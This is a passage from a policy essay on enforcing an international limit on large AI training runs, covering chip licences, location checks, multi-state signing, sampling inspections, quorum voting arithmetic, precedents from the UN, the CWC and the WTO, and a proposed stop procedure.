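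Combining the meter with an expiring licence would allow some enforcement. The licence is a short digital message that allows a particular chip to work until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature using a matching public key that the manufacturer has built in. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops. One proposal would slow it to 1 percent of its normal speed.

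Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. A bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The checks work only when a chip is switched on and connected, and a skilled adversary might still falsify the results.

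Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device could erase its secret keys or disable itself. The second processor could report that a run had stayed below a limit without revealing the developer's methods, or stop the run at the limit unless it had signed approval.

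A FlexHEG device could not decide whether the safety case deserved approval. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a program to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone. They suggest that chips enforce only simple limits, while people examine the evidence about a model's safety. Under the example rule, the device could therefore replace much of the work of inspectors and police, but none of the reviewers' work.

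| Mechanism | What it could do under the example rule | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | Suspend a customer with no accepted safety case | Available now |
| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Near term for software versions |
| Meter | Count operations towards the limit | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence | Stop a chip whose approval has not been renewed | Needs research and development |
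| FlexHEG device | Enforce the limit and prove compliance | Needs research and development |
| Licence signed by several states | Stop one government from controlling the chips alone | Speculative |

### Licences signed by several states

A chip could hold the public keys of several governments and require signatures from one or more of them before accepting a licence. If it holds five keys and needs all five signatures to keep working, any one government can switch it off by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature to protect against abuse, but under the example rule this would let the United States or China keep its own unapproved run going. The chip could also require two, three or four signatures, so choosing the number is part of designing the chip.

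Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists several unanswered questions, including who would choose the signatories, how they would guard their keys and what would happen if one did not respond. A government in the middle of a coup or a cyberattack might be unable to sign. If its signature was required, hospitals and banks could lose the use of their chips.

Aarne and Petrie also compare these devices with ones that only report what chips are doing. If a government broke an agreement based on reports, its rivals could immediately abandon their own restraint. Chips that enforce the rule themselves would hold rivals back for longer. If one government secretly found a flaw that freed its own chips from the limit, then refused to sign the update to fix it, its rivals' chips would still be limited. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable, unless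 a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking it.

### Who could still misuse the devices

Requiring several signatures would not protect a country that held none of the keys. Five governments that held keys could agree to switch off a sixth country's chips during a trade dispute and call it a safety measure. Ansari points out that the IAEA has no comparable power to disable a nuclear plant remotely. A government that licensed each chip separately could also cut off a domestic university or news organisation that had criticised it.

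The companies that design and make the devices could also build in a secret way to control them. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking devices, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of control.

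Rival countries could design the device together and justify each choice to one another, or each could supply a processor, with the chip working only when both processors agreed. They could restrict the devices to specialised AI chips, so that governments could not use them to control personal computers and phones. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that every chip should always allow some basic uses, such as work in small clusters and running models that authorities have already approved. These protections would make abuse harder. Governments would still need an international body to maintain the shared design and oversee production, but it would need fewer powers than it would without the devices.

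### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors would still have to check the devices for tampering, but they would not need to examine every chip. If 1 percent of the declared chips break the rule, each randomly chosen chip has a 0.99 chance of complying, so a random sample of *n* chips has a 0.99^*n* chance of missing every violation. For a sample of 299 this is just under 5 percent, which gives the inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

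The number of chips inspectors must sample hardly depends on the total, as long as the total is large. If a country used thirty thousand of its three million declared chips, or 1 percent, for a secret run, a sample of 299 would be enough. If it used only 0.1 percent, the inspectors would need to sample 2,995.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every bad chip. If half the bad chips passed inspection, the sample would have to double to 598. If one check in every thousand gave a false alarm, a sample of 299 would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one, so inspectors would need a second test before they reported a breach.

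Inspectors might not have to visit data centres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about nine in every 2,000 each year in one study, so removing a few more should cause little disruption. An international version would need somewhere more neutral than an American embassy.

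Inspectors can sample only declared chips, so they could examine every declared chip in a country and learn nothing about thirty thousand others in a secret warehouse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that the value of monitoring how chips are used depends on how much of the total stock the monitors cover. MIRI's plan to gather chips into monitored sites is one way to increase that coverage.

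An authority could use factory records to work out how many chips were missing. If manufacturers had made five million and owners could account for only 4.95 million, 50,000 would be missing, which is more than enough for the example run. The authority might not find them, but if the chips needed expiring licences, it could refuse to renew those licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for cases in which a government claims to have lost chips by accident. Refusing renewal would not work on older chips made without the devices, which would include every chip in use today.

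### How long the devices would take

Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such devices, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Training methods would keep improving in the meantime. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability continued to halve every eight months. After five and a half years it would have fallen about 300-fold, and a run equivalent to the example would need about a hundred of today's chips for three months. After eight years it would have fallen about 4,000-fold, and the same run would need only seven or eight chips for three months. The exemption for small clusters would by then allow the training runs the rule was supposed to prevent.

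Equipment outside the chips might be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing verification devices in data centres and building a shared data centre where rival states could check one another's records without exposing secrets. It concludes that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Governments could use this equipment with chips that data centres already have.

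Avellar and Grunewald focus on measures that could be ready in about a year, such as software location checks, stricter checks on customers and random requests for chips. BIS could introduce these without waiting for new hardware, and they would give governments some experience of verification before they had to rely on it for a treaty. The measures would mostly show where chips were and who was using them. An authority would still need the cooperation of the data centre, or of the government that controlled it, to learn whether a particular run had an accepted safety case.

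## How many parties should it take to order or block a stop?

Police, a cloud company or the chips themselves might carry out a stop, but somebody has to order it first. An authority can spread the power to order a stop without adding new bodies, by changing how many of its members must agree and what happens if they don't. However, a rule that makes it easier to stop a dangerous run usually makes it easier to stop a lawful one too.

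### Choosing the quorum

Suppose five independent parties vote on each suspected breach of the example rule, and the quorum is the number of votes required to stop a run. Each party has an 80 percent chance of voting to stop a run that broke the rule, and a 10 percent chance of voting to stop a lawful run, whether by mistake or to hurt a rival. These numbers are invented.

If one vote is enough, a real breach continues only if all five parties fail to act, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. But a lawful run continues only if all five leave it alone, which has a chance of 0.9^5, or 59 percent. With a quorum of three, the authority stops the run if three, four or five parties vote for it. There are ten ways to choose three parties out of five, and five ways to choose four, so the chance of stopping a real breach is:

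10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 0.8^5 = 94%

| Votes needed for a stop | Refusals needed to block it | Real breach stopped | Lawful run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 0.001% |

A single party would stop 80 percent of real breaches and 10 percent of lawful runs. Five parties with a quorum of two or three would stop more of the breaches and fewer of the lawful runs, so in this example sharing the decision makes the authority more effective as well as harder to abuse. Requiring all five to agree would stop almost no lawful runs but would let two thirds of real breaches continue.

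The choice between two and three parties depends on how often suspicions are right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 of every 100 suspected runs are real breaches. Lowering the quorum from three to two would stop about 0.5 more breaches and 6.6 more lawful runs, so it makes sense only if missing a breach is at least 13 times as bad as stopping a lawful run. Lowering it again to one makes sense only if missing a breach is about 460 times as bad.

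Someone who thinks an unapproved run could cause a catastrophe may well accept the 13. The ratio also depends on what the parties are voting on. A two-week pause harms a lawful developer much less than a permanent stop does, which is a good reason to require fewer votes for a pause.

### Parties that vote together

All of this assumes the parties judge independently. If three of the five always vote the same way, a quorum of three gives the same result as a single party, stopping 80 percent of real breaches and 10 percent of lawful runs. The other two parties can't order a stop without the bloc or block one it wants. Raising the quorum to four helps because the bloc then needs at least one of the other two to agree, and the authority would stop 77 percent of real breaches and 1.9 percent of lawful runs.

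Allies might form such a bloc on purpose, but honest governments can also form one by accident if they all rely on the same faulty intelligence.

Some voters may also side with the accused developer. If one of the five is the developer's own government and always votes against a stop, a quorum of three stops 82 percent of real breaches instead of 94 percent. If one ally always votes with that government, the figure falls to 51 percent, and with two allies it falls to zero.

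### What happens when nobody decides

A voting rule also needs a default for missing votes. Suppose each party has a 20 percent chance of missing the deadline, perhaps because its ministers disagree. If a stop needs three votes in favour, missing votes help the accused, and the chance of stopping a real breach falls from 94 to 75 percent. If every accusation instead leads to a stop unless three parties vote against it, missing votes help the accuser. The authority would then stop 97 percent of real breaches, but it would also stop 14 percent of lawful runs, up from 0.5 percent under the first rule. The two rules would always give the same result if everyone voted on time.

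The UN Security Council's default favours the accused, because a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and any permanent member can veto it. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and Somalia and Pakistan abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the Council split exactly the same way on 27 October, over whether to adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran. Vetoes do not apply to procedural questions, so the meeting went ahead.

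The Chemical Weapons Convention favours the accuser instead. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the treaty's Executive Council 12 hours to cancel the inspection. The Council can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

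The Executive Council has 41 members, and cancelling an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries in the dispute sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, so any nine of them can keep the inspection going by not voting to cancel it. A great power would need many allies to keep inspectors out legally. But as of 2025 no country had ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether the procedure would work against a government that refused to let inspectors in. Countries may hold back because they fear exposing their intelligence sources or provoking a demand in return. These inspections also only establish facts, and wrongly shutting down a data centre would do more damage than an unnecessary inspection.

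### Trade rulings and the empty court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further. Under the system it replaced in 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Now the WTO adopts a ruling by a dispute panel unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Diplomats call this negative consensus.

It does not apply if either side appeals first. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has no judges because appointing them requires ordinary consensus and the United States has blocked it for years. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) dates the hundredth refusal to 25 September 2026. The United States officially explains its refusal in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), saying that the dispute system was never intended to make new rules and that its departures from the agreed text have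 hurt American interests.

A country that loses a case can therefore appeal to a court with no judges, and the ruling never takes effect. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 of these "appeals into the void". The United States itself made one in February 2026, over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

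The system has not collapsed. Many losing countries choose not to appeal, and China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up an interim arrangement in 2020 to hear one another's appeals. The WTO's head has urged Indonesia to join it (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026), but the United States has stayed out. On 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel to review American duties on its goods (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

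An AI authority could make the same mistake by protecting its orders from vetoes while letting one member leave the appeal court without judges.

### Sanctions that returned by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented Security Council vetoes from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to vote on continuing sanctions relief, and the old sanctions returned unless it voted to do so (UN News, 2025). Russia or China therefore couldn't use a veto to protect Iran, but any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto continued relief.

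France, Germany and Britain reported a breach in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes for and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)* records the same split a week later on a proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

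Reversing the default brought the sanctions back but did not settle whether they were legal. Russia and China say that the three European governments had no valid grounds for using the procedure and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. Iran repeated that claim in a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to bring the sanctions back two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said it no longer had the right to do so.

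Russia and China could also still obstruct the monitoring. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions did not meet once in the year after the Council revived it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries rejected all eight experts whom UN officials proposed for the monitoring panel. The panel had therefore never started work when their vetoes ended its mandate in September 2026.

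The sanctions could return without anyone's consent, but the committee needed agreement on a chair and the panel on its members. An AI agreement with automatic penalties should also make its monitoring continue automatically, and it should say exactly who may start the procedure, because a country that rejects the outcome will look for a flaw there. The 30 days allowed for Iran would still be too long for a training run, because the example run would be nearly a third finished by then.

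### An off-switch that several countries share

Multi-sovereign AI deterrence is a proposal to combine a strong central body with a low quorum for stopping it. It builds on MAIM, a scheme to deter dangerous AI projects with threats of sabotage. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. Its members would hold remote off-switches, which a minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, could use together. The organisation could also punish a member by limiting its access to AI models or compute, and heavier penalties would need more votes.

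The low quorum is meant to prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project, while requiring more than a handful of countries to agree. With 20 independent members and the voting chances used earlier, a six-vote quorum would stop a dangerous project almost every time and a harmless one about 1 percent of the time. If six allies always voted together, they could use the off-switch by themselves, and the chance of stopping a harmless project would rise to about 10 percent.

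This would give members a real check on the central body, because they could halt its work, but they could not see everything it did or build a rival system. The organisation would also both supervise safety and coordinate development, which removes the separation between regulator and developer that makes a coup harder. Carlsmith thinks the need to make everyone hold back together is the most direct source of pressure to centralise power, and this proposal accepts a great deal of centralisation to get that restraint.

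The quorum would not apply to everything, either. In extreme cases any country with the means could attack a site on its own, so one state would again be enough to use force. The remote switches might rely on chip licences signed by several governments, a system nobody has built. The United States and China would also have to put most of their best chips where other countries could turn them off. The plan would try to persuade reluctant governments partly through warnings that begin with economic pressure and could end in missile strikes. That seems at least as likely to start a conflict as to produce an agreement.

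Six countries that could halt frontier AI for as long as they liked might use that power to bargain over other issues, such as trade. A time limit on each stop would make this harder.

### Safeguards and the time they take

A temporary order lapses unless the parties renew it. Using temporary orders hardly slows enforcement, because a few parties can order a pause while the rest study the evidence. In American federal courts, a judge can similarly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping thirty thousand chips idle for two weeks would cost about $20 million, or 1 percent of what the developer in the earlier example hoped to gain by breaking the rule.

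Renewing an order too often makes it unreliable. If five parties held a new vote every two weeks with a quorum of three, a justified stop would have only about a 70 percent chance of surviving six votes. A rival could also make a new accusation each time an order lapsed, so a second order should require new evidence.

Separating the accuser from the judges adds a few days, since the judges have to study a case they did not prepare. Suppose an inspectorate brings cases against 90 percent of real breaches and 20 percent of lawful runs, and three of five other parties must then agree to order a stop. If their mistakes are independent, they will stop 85 percent of real breaches and fewer than 0.2 percent of lawful runs. The inspectorate may still ignore a breach by a country it depends on.

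Court review could take months. If an appeal suspended the stop, a developer could finish training before the hearing. Keeping the stop in force during the appeal would prevent this, but a developer that had done nothing wrong would have to wait. A 30-day deadline for the court would limit that wait. Keeping judges in office until successors replace them could prevent the kind of vacancies that disabled the WTO's appeals body.

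Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless members renew it, can give more power to countries with a veto, though they do not delay any particular stop. Libnanews' *Yemen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Security Council renewed an asset freeze and travel bans in Yemen for a year, while the arms embargo there has no comparable annual deadline. A permanent member could therefore end the asset freeze by vetoing its next renewal, but it would have to persuade the Council to pass a resolution to end the embargo. An AI authority could avoid this problem by letting a majority renew its powers.

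The authority can publish its reasons without delaying a stop if it issues the order first and explains it within a week. Outsiders could then compare cases and notice if the authority was stricter with one country's developers. A full explanation might reveal a trade secret or an informant, so the public might get a summary while the court sees everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses publicity to discourage obstruction. If the accused country refuses to admit an observer from the accusing country, the inspectors must record the refusal in a report that goes to every member.

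### A stop procedure for the example rule

The procedure below assumes an inspectorate with no vote and a pool of seven parties. For each case, the authority draws five voters by lot from the parties that are home to neither the developer nor the data centre. The developer can end a stop at any time by getting its safety case accepted.

| Deadline | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The inspectorate presents evidence of an unapproved run | No case begins, but the inspectorate must give reasons if a party has asked it to act |
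| 24 hours | The developer shows that it has an accepted safety case or that the run is below 10^26 operations | The case goes to a vote |
| 48 hours | Two of the five voters order a 14-day pause | The run continues |
| 48 hours after the order | The host state makes sure the run has stopped | Other members restrict trade and chip sales, unless four of the five voters object |
| End of the pause | Three of the five voters extend the stop for 90 days | The pause lapses, and a new case requires new evidence |
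| 30 days after an appeal | A court upholds or cancels the stop | The stop continues until its 90 days end |
| Every 90 days | Three of the five voters renew the stop | The stop lapses |

If each voter had a 20 percent chance of missing the deadline, the authority would still pause about 94 percent of real breaches, along with 5 percent of the lawful runs that came to a vote. If everyone voted on time but two allies always voted together, those two could order a pause on their own. They would need a third vote to extend it, and the authority would extend 90 percent of justified stops and 2.8 percent of unjustified ones. The real error rates might be lower, because whether a developer has an accepted safety case is usually a simple question of fact, although estimating the size of a run from outside is harder.

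The procedure can take up to four days from the inspectorate's evidence to the shutdown. That is fast enough to stop the example run if the inspectorate notices it within two months. For a ten-day run on three hundred thousand chips, the inspectorate would have only five or six days to notice it.

No party can veto the order, but the voters rely on the host government to cut the power. Most host governments would probably comply to avoid losing trade and chips, though the United States or China might decide to put up with the restrictions until the run was finished.
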